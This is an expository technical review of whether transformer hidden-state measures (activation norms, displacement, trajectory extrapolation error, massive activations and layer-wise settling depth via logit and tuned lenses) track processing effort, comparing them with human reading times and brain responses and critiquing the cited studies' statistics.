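Functional brain imaging tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are more active, and researchers often take a stronger response to mean that a region is working harder. Neurons use more energy when they fire more often, but a transformer does the same arithmetic on large numbers as on small ones, so larger activations, or larger changes in them, do not mean that it is doing more work. The size of activations or of their changes could still indicate effort indirectly, if hard inputs reliably made either one larger.

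### Four measures of size and change

The length, or norm, of a vector *v* is written ‖*v*‖ and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the table, *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at word *t* after layer ℓ.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | ‖*h*(ℓ, *t*)‖ | A word's vector with zero |
| Update norm | ‖*h*(ℓ, *t*) − *h*(ℓ−1, *t*)‖ | The same word before and after one layer |
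| Displacement | ‖*h*(ℓ, *t*) − *h*(ℓ, *t*−1)‖ | Two neighbouring words at the same layer |
| Trajectory extrapolation error | ‖*h*(ℓ, *t*) − *ĥ*(ℓ, *t*)‖ | A word's vector with the position that earlier words point to |

The predicted position *ĥ* comes from fitting a straight line to the vectors of the last few words and extending it by one step. With three words, the least-squares line gives

*ĥ*(*t*) = [4*h*(*t*−1) + *h*(*t*−2) − 2*h*(*t*−3)] / 3

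Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the last three words were at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The line through them predicts that the next word will be at (3, 0). If it is, its displacement is 1 and its error is 0. A word at (2, 1) also has a displacement of 1, but its error is 1.4 because it changed direction. A word that stays at (2, 0) has a displacement of 0 and an error of 1.

Displacement has one advantage over the activation norm: it cancels out anything two neighbouring vectors have in common. Its weakness is that it compares the vectors of two different words, such as "dog" and "of", which differ however easy the sentence is.

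### Why the next layer ignores length

Llama and many other recent models normalise the residual stream with a function called RMSNorm, which, leaving out learned scaling factors, is

RMSNorm(*h*) = √*d* · *h* / ‖*h*‖

where *d* is the number of entries in the vector. The vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) is twice as long and gives exactly the same result, so the next layer can't tell them apart.

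The difference matters later, because each layer adds its update to the unnormalised vector. If a layer adds (4, −3) to (3, 4), the sum is (7, 1), and the direction changes by 45 degrees. If it adds the same update to (6, 8), the sum is (10, 5), and the direction changes by only 27 degrees. An update norm therefore means little unless we divide it by the length of the vector being updated. Vectors also tend to grow as updates accumulate, so later layers need larger updates to change the direction by the same amount. We would expect update norms to grow towards the end of the network even if later layers changed the direction no more than earlier ones.

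McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) write in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a vector's length matters little when the model makes predictions. It matters more during training, because normalisation shrinks the error signal that reaches a long vector.

### Massive activations

Massive activations, the few extremely large numbers in the residual stream, can account for almost all of a vector's length. For example, a vector of 4,096 ones has a length of 64, but changing one entry to 1,000 raises the length to about 1,002.

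Massive activations occur mostly on the first token of a text and depend little on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position, and over 98 percent developed massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward network amplifies enormously. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way.

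In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network in the second of 32 layers creates the massive activations. They stay in the residual stream until layer 31, which cancels them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces them to one layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. After that layer, the first token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle of the network, regardless of the text. Sun and colleagues found that in some models, two early layers build up the massive activations.

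Researchers disagree about whether massive activations serve a purpose. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. This suggests that a differently designed model can do without them. LLaMA-2-7B's performance collapsed when researchers set its massive activations to zero, but a trained model can depend on values that a different design would have made unnecessary.

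*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that massive activations do serve a function. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratchpad and a protected channel for the answer, on the theory that massive activations arise because one stream serves both purposes. The outlier reappeared in the protected channel, smaller but more concentrated on the first token. However, in the same experiment, an ordinary model with normalised queries and keys reached about the same perplexity with almost no concentration on that token. The result shows that training tends to produce the outlier in Vemula's design, but not that a model needs it.

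The size of massive activations also depends on training. When McClendon and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, the peak size of the massive activations was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of that strength, so four times as much decay would about halve the peak. They also found that three copies of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starting points, had no overlap in their three largest dimensions. The same raw norm can therefore mean different things in different models.

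### What remains after removing the outliers

Massive activations can also make an average norm depend on the length of the text. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 50. The average is 145 for a text of ten tokens and 59.5 for a text of a hundred. The longer text seems to produce less activity, even though the tokens after the first have the same norm in both texts.

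Leaving out the first token solves that problem, but the lengths of the remaining vectors vary little. If a vector contains 4,096 independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, its length averages 64 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, because chance differences among so many numbers largely cancel out. The numbers in a transformer aren't independent, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found a similar concentration of lengths in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Experiments in the same paper that altered the vectors also indicated that the models' behaviour depended on direction, not length. Small differences in length could still carry information, but researchers would have to show that they do.

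### Norms and hard problems

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for norms as a measure of effort. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into a small number of learned features. They selected the features that were more active when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The activity of these features and the norm both rose sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers. Their rank correlation across layers ranged from .84 to .88 in four models.

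Both quantities grow with depth, which could account for much of this correlation. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the norm tracks the activity of reasoning features, but the proof assumes that reasoning adds a component at right angles to everything else in the vector. Any other content added at right angles would lengthen the vector too. The increase in length is also small. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a component of length 3 at right angles to a vector of length 10 gives a length of only 10.4.

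They also shrank the highest-norm vectors in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length, which harmed accuracy much more than shrinking the vectors of the same share of tokens chosen at random. This shows that the model is sensitive to changes in those vectors, but they may have included massive activations. Their main example uses Qwen3-14B, in which Sun and colleagues found that massive activations last until the final layer. A better comparison would leave out the first token and any punctuation marks that carry massive activations.

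Zhang and colleagues report larger norms on hard benchmarks, such as competition mathematics, than on easier ones. But they add up the norms of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses get higher totals even if no individual vector has a larger norm. Better evidence comes from an experiment that added an earlier high-norm vector to the residual stream whenever the norm peaked. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 60 to 67 percent, while a comparable method based on output entropy lowered it to 57 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. The norm-based method also helped on most other benchmarks, though usually by less.

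Input length is also a problem for head norms. *CircuitLens* (2026) measures the peak output norm, over each problem, of each attention head associated with reasoning. These norms explained 1.57 percent of the variance in problem difficulty, while input length explained 4.36 percent. The norms correlated with input length at .57 before the researchers corrected for length.

Activation norms can fall as a task gets harder. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five models the same problems surrounded by different numbers of irrelevant ones. With 49 irrelevant problems, average accuracy fell by about 14 points on mathematics and 15 on questions about chains of events. The average activation norm also fell sharply as they added irrelevant problems, whereas it should have risen if more activity meant more work.

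Some of this fall could arise because the first token's massive norm is averaged over more tokens in a longer prompt. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left prompt length out of the 30 features they used to detect distracting prompts, but an average norm can still depend on length. Their combined score barely changed when they made the problems themselves harder, even though accuracy dropped by 17 points on mathematics and 57 on analogies. They designed the score to ignore that kind of difficulty, so it can't serve as a general measure of effort.

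### Norms and human readers

No published study appears to have regressed reading times on the raw norms of a transformer's hidden states. The closest studies concern whole vectors, the information that words carry, or other kinds of networks.

Tsipidi and colleagues predicted eye-tracking times from entire hidden states. Early layers did well on measures such as first fixation duration, while surprisal did better on total reading time. A regression on the whole vector can use its direction as well as its length, so these results don't show that length matters.

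There is some reason to expect a link through word meaning. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. They found that the squared norm reflects how much a word reveals about the words around it:

information gain(*w*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *w*) · ln [*p*(*v* | *w*) / *p*(*v*)]

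Here *p*(*v*) is the overall frequency of word *v*, and *p*(*v* | *w*) is its frequency near *w*. A word like "the" appears near almost everything, so it barely changes which other words are likely nearby, while "carburettor" makes "engine" much more likely. The result held after spurious effects of word frequency were removed. A norm of this kind may well correlate with reading time, but it reflects the word itself rather than how difficult the word is in a particular sentence. Anyone testing norms on readers would need to control for this word-level effect.

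The idea that effort is the size of a change has a longer history in research on the N400. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) describes the Sentence Gestalt model, a neural network that predicts the meaning of a whole sentence as each word arrives. In that model, the N400 is proportional to the total change in the network's internal activations:

N400 ∝ Σₖ |φₖ(after the word) − φₖ(before the word)|

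The formula closely resembles the one for displacement, but φ always represents the meaning of the sentence so far, so a change in φ is a revision of that meaning. A transformer builds a separate vector for each token, so the difference between neighbouring vectors combines any such revision with the difference between the words themselves.

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, is closer to the Sentence Gestalt model because it carries one running state forward. At each token it computes a timestep, which controls how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) found that the timesteps in most layers predicted reading times on their own. They also explained variation that surprisal and the usual controls did not. In the best layer, they accounted for 22 percent of the variance without any controls. This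 supports using the size of an update to predict human effort, though the evidence comes from Mamba rather than transformers.

### Deviation from a path

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested both displacement and trajectory extrapolation error on human readers. The theory is that a reader's interpretation develops in some direction, and that a word forcing it to change direction takes extra effort, even if the word is predictable. The main analysis used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and fitted the extrapolation line to the previous three words.

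The larger test used the Natural Stories corpus, with 845,479 self-paced reading times from 181 people. Extrapolation error correlated only weakly with surprisal (.044), so it wasn't simply another measure of unexpectedness. Words with low surprisal but high error included "and", "as" and "that", which are common but start a new part of the sentence. The reverse was true of words such as "ocean" and "manor", which are rare but fit the story.

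Barenholtz then regressed the logarithm of reading time on displacement and extrapolation error together, along with surprisal, word length, frequency, position and the previous word's reading time. Greater displacement predicted faster reading (coefficient −0.008), and greater extrapolation error predicted slower reading (+0.001). Barenholtz concludes that a large change makes reading easier if it continues the current path, and that leaving the path makes reading harder.

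If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as the method section implies, a word that normally takes 335 milliseconds to read would take about 2.7 milliseconds less when displacement is one standard deviation greater, and about 0.3 milliseconds more when extrapolation error is one standard deviation greater. Adding extrapolation error to the regression with surprisal improved the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, by only 2.5 points, a log-likelihood gain of about 2.3 over all 845,479 reading times.

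The opposite signs also depend on the model. In Pythia, displacement and extrapolation error predicted reading times in the same direction. Extrapolation error still improved the predictions, by 67 points for Pythia-160M and 13 for Pythia-410M, in data from 100 readers. The evidence that extrapolation error helps predict reading times is therefore stronger than the evidence that its effect generally runs opposite to that of displacement.

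The second test used 24 garden-path sentences from Huang and colleagues' dataset, with reading times at the word that reveals the misreading and the two words after it. Here the choice of layer and window made a large difference to the results.

| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Words in the window | Improvement over surprisal and controls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 56.4 |

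Barenholtz writes that a three-word window at layer 6 consistently outperformed longer windows, but two of the longer windows in this table did better. The theory does not explain why a five-word window fails at layer 6 when three-word and seven-word windows work. Extrapolation error also varied mainly from sentence to sentence, and its contribution shrank when the regression allowed each sentence its own average reading time. With only 24 sentences, it is hard to tell whether readers were responding to the change of direction or to something else about particular sentences.

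Barenholtz also tested whether the hidden states follow a path at all, by comparing the fitted direction with the step to the current word. The measure was the absolute value of cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors along the same line. At layer 6, the average was 0.44 for that step and 0.10 for the next one. Barenholtz took the 0.44 as evidence of short-lived continuity, since unrelated random vectors would average about 0.03.

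But the fitted direction and the step to the current word are related, because both depend on the previous word's vector. If every word's vector were an independent random point around a common centre, their cosine similarity would be about −0.5 for a three-word window, because a step away from a random point usually leads back towards the centre. Taking the absolute value removes the minus sign, so the observed 0.44 is close to what we would expect if there were no path. The same calculation gives 0.45 for a five-word window, where Barenholtz observed 0.39.

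If the vectors behave roughly like independent points, extrapolation error mostly measures how unusual the recent words' vectors are. The previous word has the largest weight in the formula and would contribute about half of the expected squared error. Because of spillover, the measure could predict reading times by reflecting the difficulty of the previous word. The controls include that word's reading time but not its length, frequency or surprisal.

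Massive activations, which GPT-2 also has, may have affected the correlations too. Barenholtz ran each story through the model in overlapping chunks. If the analysis kept windows that included the first word of a chunk, a few enormous errors could hide a relationship with surprisal in the remaining words. This might also explain why displacement and extrapolation error correlated at only .16, even though both depend heavily on the vectors of the current and previous words. Repeating the analysis without those windows, and with controls for the previous word, would be a simple check.

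### Sentence boundaries

Sentence boundaries provide another test, because people slow down on the last word of a sentence and speed up on the first word of the next. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran the Natural Stories texts through Qwen3-4B and compared the results with human reading times at these boundaries. They measured the change between neighbouring tokens by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), which ignores vector length.

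People read slowest on the last word of a sentence, but the model's hidden states changed most one word later, just after the boundary. Its surprisal also peaked after the boundary. The path of the hidden states was straightest on the last word, so neither the size of the change nor the sharpness of the turn matched the human slowdown.

This difference in timing may help explain why greater displacement in GPT-2 predicted faster reading. People read quickly at the start of a sentence. If GPT-2's vectors also change most there, a regression that doesn't mark sentence boundaries could give displacement a negative coefficient even if large changes don't make reading easier.

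## Settling depth: how many layers a prediction needs

A transformer runs every token through all its layers, but its prediction of the next token often changes little after some earlier layer. The layer where the prediction stabilizes is called the settling depth. Researchers use it to measure effort, assuming that layers stand in for time. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so a prediction that settles at layer 4 of 12 took fewer steps than one that settles at layer 11, and predictions for easy inputs should settle early.

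Brain recordings give some support to the comparison between layer depth and human processing time. In an experiment summarized by Neuroscience News, people listened to a 30-minute story while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 matched later brain activity, particularly in Broca's area and other language regions.

A word's settling depth, like its surprisal, is fixed before the model receives the word, whereas a reader's gaze duration also includes the time taken to recognise the word. Settling depth can therefore measure how hard a word was to predict, but not how hard it was to process once the model received it.

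### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer, can mislead when that layer stores information in a different form from the last one. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer ℓ:

*p*_ℓ = softmax(*W* · norm(*A*_ℓ *h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ))

The matrix *A*_ℓ and the vector *b*_ℓ convert the layer's vector *h*_ℓ into the form the output step takes as input. Training adjusts them to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, and leaves the model unchanged.

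*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows why the correction matters. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave some tokens systematically too much or too little probability until the very end of the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit lens gives "the" an average probability of 2 percent at layer 10, and the last layer gives it 6 percent. Anyone who knows this can predict at layer 10 that the probability will rise. A rational observer would already have adjusted for a predictable rise like this. The rise is therefore not evidence that the model is revising its prediction, and may only be an error in how the logit lens decodes layer 10. The tuned lens didn't have this bias, and its predictions had much lower perplexity.

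The tuned lens can mislead too. Because it learns to reproduce the final prediction, it may extract information from a middle layer that the model uses only later, which would make predictions seem to settle earlier than they do. A poorly trained lens could have the opposite effect. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the publicly released lenses as severely undertrained. The tuned-lens reading studies below use these released lenses.

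### Early layers for fast measures, late layers for slow ones

Kuribayashi and colleagues computed surprisal at every layer of 21 models and compared it with 15 human datasets. The table gives some of their logit-lens results. Each number is the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models.

| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
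|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| UCL, gaze duration | 22.6 | 25.1 | 5.0 |
| UCL, N400 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |
| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | 7.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Filler sentences, Maze | 4.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |

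Natural Stories gives the clearest contrast because people read the same text in both self-paced reading and the slower Maze task. Early layers fit the self-paced times best, while late layers fit the Maze times best. The self-paced times may come from the release with the alignment error, but early and middle layers also fit gaze durations in Dundee and UCL better than late layers do. The layers that best fit the N400, which is slower than gaze duration, are generally later than those that best fit gaze duration.

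Several datasets don't follow this pattern. For the filler sentences, which come from earlier experiments, late layers fit even self-paced reading and gaze duration best. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that these sentences may be more complex. In Wlotko and Federmeier's 2012 N400 dataset, the earliest layers fit best with either lens. The earliest layers also fit the N400 in UCL best with the logit lens, but with the tuned lens the gain rose from 11.3 in the first fifth of layers to 37.1 in the last, so that exception probably comes from the logit lens. An exploratory analysis of other measures, including the time readers spend on a word when they return to it, didn't confirm that slower responses fit later layers.

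Layer-wise surprisal also changes the finding that larger models fit reading times worse. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fit the human data as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze times for Natural Stories. This comparison favours large models because a model with more layers has more chances of a good score, and the number of layers ranged from 6 to 64. Riccio and Maturo point out that the analysis also chose and scored the best layer on the same data. Selection can't explain the whole result, because in models with at least a billion parameters, typically around 80 percent of the layers beat the best last-layer score in the same family.

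In 13 languages, the last layer was again usually not the best. However, the best layers came later than in English, and larger models still did worse in several languages.

These results can be explained without treating layers as a measure of time. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles bigram surprisal, which uses only the previous word, while surprisal from late layers resembles that of their most accurate model. Early layers may therefore fit fast measures because they use less context. This agrees with Michaelov and Levy's argument that the eyes often move on before the reader has used the wider context. If this explanation is right, a separate bigram model might predict gaze durations about as well as an early layer does, and the early layer's fit would not show how long the large model took to reach its prediction.

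Kuribayashi and others published a follow-up in 2026, *Dual alignment between language model layers and human sentence processing*. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) report in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* that the follow-up found early layers fit ordinary reading better, while late layers better captured the difficulty of syntactically demanding sentences. This difference supports an explanation based on the type of processing, since reading speed alone would not predict it.

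### Other languages and other readers

A layer's surprisal is a single number, so it leaves out most of what the layer's vector contains. Tsipidi and colleagues used the whole vector as input to a regression, with a penalty to limit overfitting. They used mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector, and eye-tracking data in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. The table shows how much each predictor reduced the mean squared error on the English Provo corpus, so larger numbers are better.

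| Measure | Surprisal | Best whole vector | Best logit-lens surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 2.3 | 17.9 (layer 2) | 2.3 (layer 24) |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 (layer 2) | 41.3 (layer 24) |
| Total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 (layer 2) | 298.9 (layer 24) |

Early vectors did not predict fast measures better than surprisal in every language. Surprisal predicted gaze duration better in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, and in Turkish, adding the vectors made predictions worse than using word length and frequency alone. Surprisal did not always predict total reading time better either, since an early vector beat it in the English part of MECO.

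Whole vectors generally predicted reading times best in early layers, but logit-lens surprisal predicted them best near the final layer, even for gaze duration. This may be partly because Tsipidi and colleagues took the vector at the word itself, while surprisal depends on the vector at the previous token. An early vector still largely identifies the current word, so a regression with 2,048 coefficients can learn which words people read slowly. That would improve the predictions even if the vector contained nothing about effort.

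To test for chance fits, Tsipidi and colleagues trained the same regressions on shuffled reading times, and these regressions did worse. They did not run the same comparison with a randomly weighted model, whose vectors also identify words, because it would have taken too much compute. Riccio and Maturo cite 2026 work by Lin and others in which untrained networks reproduced much of the fit obtained with vectors from trained networks of the same size.

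Hayakawa and Saggion asked whether the best layers also depend on the reader. They used data from 1,001 people reading 12 texts in English as a second language, and compared the quarter who scored highest on a vocabulary test with the quarter who scored lowest. For each of 12 models, they calculated Predictive Depth, which is the average layer, weighted by each layer's gain in log-likelihood, divided by the number of layers. If a ten-layer model had gains of 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 6, its Predictive Depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / (10 × 4), or 0.3.

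For gaze duration, Predictive Depth was greater for readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models. The average difference was 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model, but it falls to about 0.01 without two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. For total reading time, the difference nearly disappeared. Predictive Depth was also greater for total reading time than for gaze duration in all 12 models for the stronger readers and in 10 for the weaker ones, as we would expect if slower measures fit later layers.

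Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that people with smaller vocabularies start relying on context earlier, to compensate for words they don't know well. Predictive Depth describes which layers' surprisals fit a group of readers, and the model does the same computation for both groups. Hayakawa and Saggion warn that greater Predictive Depth doesn't mean more difficulty or a heavier mental load.

They also tested on new texts, which Kuribayashi and colleagues had not done. They chose the best layer using 11 texts and predicted gaze durations on the twelfth. The chosen layer beat the last one in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the improvements were tiny. In the largest, the average error in the logarithm of gaze duration fell from 0.0889 to 0.0867. The advantage of middle layers therefore seems real but of little practical use for predicting gaze durations.

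### A settling depth for every word

To test whether people read a word more slowly when the model's prediction of it settles late, researchers need a separate depth for each word rather than one layer for the whole dataset. Riccio and Maturo ran this test on 81,957 words from eight English reading corpora, using the tuned lens with ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families.

The most direct measures of settling depth did not improve predictions of reading times on held-out text once the regression included surprisal and the other controls. One was the earliest layer from which the model's top guess no longer changes. Another was the point after which the word's surprisal stays close to its final value, differing by no more than 10 percent of its range across layers.

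A third measure did better. It averages the positions of all the changes in a word's surprisal, weighted by their size:

*D* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ · |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁| / Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁|

Here *s*ᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer *i*, and *v*ᵢ is the midpoint of that layer's step on a scale from 0 to 1. In a four-layer model, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If a word's surprisal starts at 10 and is 4, 3, 3 and 3 after the four layers, most of the drop comes early and *D* is 0.16. If it starts at 10 and is 10, 9, 8 and 3 after the four layers, most of the same drop comes late and *D* is 0.77.

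People read words with a high *D* more slowly than equally surprising words with a low *D*, and they also read the next word more slowly. For GPT-2 models and a corpus of newspaper articles called OneStop, a one-standard-deviation increase in *D* lengthened reading time by about 1 percent on each word. Reading time here is the time from first fixating a word to moving past it, including any looks back. Across the pooled data, *D* improved the log-likelihood by 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, compared with 12.05 thousandths for surprisal. The gain disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers before calculating *D*, and there was no gain when they used the logit lens on untrained networks.

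These controls make the effect hard to dismiss as an artefact, but it is small and uneven across corpora. GPT-2's gain came almost entirely from OneStop, and Pythia's came mostly from Natural Stories. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample of all possible corpora, the average gain was 0.07, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. A comparison with shuffled layers, which corrects for the penalty of adding useless predictors, gave a clearer average of 0.23.

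Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations. The first is that a prediction that needs more computation from the model may also take people more effort. The second is that the probabilities in a reader's mind may not match those at any single layer, so combining several layers gives a better estimate. A word's average surprisal over all layers, which ignores their order, gave about half the gain on its own. Adding *D* to that average brought a further 0.10, which was not quite significant. The second explanation, which doesn't involve effort in the model, therefore seems more likely.

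### Chicago before Springfield

Hu and colleagues studied settling in questions where people tend to think of a wrong answer first. They tested 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. Their tasks covered six domains.

| Domain | Example | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, typed answer | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | 56 people: accuracy, response time, typing |
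| Capitals, two choices | The same | 41 people: accuracy, response time |
| Animals | Whale: mammal, not fish | 108 people: accuracy, response time, mouse path |
| Gender bias | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother: woman, not man | None |
| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Accuracy, response time |
| Objects | A distorted picture of a chair | Accuracy, response time |

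For the text questions, the "change of mind" score described earlier uses the logit-lens log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one. If *m* is the lowest log-odds at any layer and is negative,

change of mind = min(0, final log-odds) − *m*

and otherwise it is zero. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. The printed formula takes the latest layer that meets this condition, which would always be the last one, but the description makes clear that they mean the earliest. If the right answer never takes the lead for good, the time to decision is the last layer.

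The invented numbers below show four ways in which an eight-layer model might handle Illinois. Positive log-odds favour Springfield and negative ones favour Chicago.

| Log-odds at layers 1 to 8 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −1.2, −2.0, −1.0, 0.4, −0.3, 1.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | Layer 7 |
| −0.5, −1.2, −2.0, −1.8, −1.5, −1.2, −0.8, −0.5 | 1.5 | Layer 8 |
| −0.5, −0.8, −1.0, −1.4, −1.5, −1.8, −2.0, −2.2 | 0 | Layer 8 |
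| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.0 | 0 | Layer 1 |

In the top row, Chicago is about seven times as probable as Springfield at layer 3, but Springfield is about 20 times as probable as Chicago at the end. Springfield first becomes more probable than Chicago at layer 5 but then falls below it again, so the decision comes at layer 7. The model in the third row never moves back towards Springfield, so it counts as having no change of mind, even though its answer is wrong.

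Real models followed similar paths. On the typed-capitals questions, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on average favoured the tempting wrong city first and then the capital. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and the largest Llama 3.1 the capital. Time to decision was generally later on questions with a tempting wrong answer than on those without one. Change of mind was also larger for the capitals and animals, but not for the gender-bias questions or the syllogisms.

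Word frequency could explain part of this result. Chicago appears in text more often than Springfield, and "fish" more often than "mammal". In the comparison questions, the right answer was often the more common word, such as Paris rather than Marseilles. A lens that gives common words too much probability in early layers would therefore make the prediction appear to switch from the tempting answer to the right one, even if the model had no conflict to resolve. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the tuned lens where one was available and found similar results, which makes this explanation less likely. Comparing tempting and neutral wrong answers of equal frequency would test it directly.

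Hu and colleagues then asked whether these measures predict human behaviour. In the animals task, people moved a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of two categories in the top corners. Someone who hesitates between "fish" and "mammal" tends to curve towards the wrong corner first. The researchers measured the area between the path and a straight line, the largest deviation from that line, the number of sideways reversals and the moment of fastest acceleration. For the typed capitals, they also counted key presses and deletions.

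Each baseline regression included the demanding set of final-layer measures described earlier. Many of the regressions, including some for response times and mouse paths, improved when a measure of how the prediction developed was added, such as change of mind or time to decision. Improvement was measured with the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the human data are with and without the added measure. Similar improvements appeared for the vision models and when the baseline measures came from a middle layer.

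The way a prediction develops therefore contains information about how hard people find a task that the final output doesn't. We can be more confident that some measures of this development help than that any particular one does. Hu and colleagues tried many combinations of model, measure and human response, and many of the measures explained almost none of the variance. The human data also covered only 42 questions in the capitals task and 19 animals in the animals task.

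Larger models didn't always predict human behaviour better. They explained more of the variance in human accuracy and response times on the syllogism and two-choice capitals tasks, but less on the animal task, and on the typed capitals task the benefit of size levelled off. Medium-sized models shifted most from the wrong answer to the right one across layers, whether or not the question had a tempting wrong answer. A plausible reason is that small models often never reach the right answer, while the largest ones favour it from an early layer.

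### The deep-thinking ratio

In February 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, applied settling depth to the models' own performance. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and proposed the deep-thinking ratio as a measure of effort. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each token the model writes, read a prediction from every layer with the logit lens.
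2. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's. This is zero if the two are identical and, measured in bits, 1 if they have no token in common.
3. Find the first layer where the divergence is at most 0.5, and treat this as the token's settling depth.
4. Count the token as a deep-thinking token if it settles at least 85 percent of the way through the network, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model.
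5. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the total number of tokens.

The threshold is fairly loose. If the last layer is certain of a token, a prediction counts as settled at a middle layer once that layer gives the token a probability of about 30 percent, assuming Chen and colleagues measure divergence in bits. The rule also uses the first layer that meets the threshold, so a prediction that meets it at layer 5 and then moves away still counts as settled at layer 5.

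In one example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while predictions of the results after plus and equals signs settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it. Settling depth appears to behave here as a measure of effort should.

The main test used eight versions of reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses per question. The average correlation with accuracy was .69 for the deep-thinking ratio and −.59 for token count. The best confidence-based measure reached .61, so the deep-thinking ratio improved on existing methods by much less than the comparison with token count suggests.

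Chen and colleagues calculated these correlations by sorting the responses into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlating the ratio with accuracy across the bins. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between responses. With 750 independent responses, a correlation of only .1 between ratio and correctness would typically become almost .8 after such binning. The reported correlations therefore show that accuracy tends to rise with the ratio, but not that the ratio is a good guide to whether a given response is right. With only five points, a correlation also normally has to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant, and 12 of the 32 reported correlations do.

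Two of the 32 correlations were negative, both on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They were −.19 for a smaller GPT-OSS model and −.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, although Qwen's was .86 on the 2025 examination. The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 examination, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence changed it from .87 to −.70. Chen and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

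A more serious problem appears when the same model reasons for longer. Of GPT-OSS-120B's low, medium and high reasoning settings, the high setting gave the best accuracy but the lowest deep-thinking ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each needing less revision in the late layers. They conclude that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings, so it can't be relied on as a general measure of effort.

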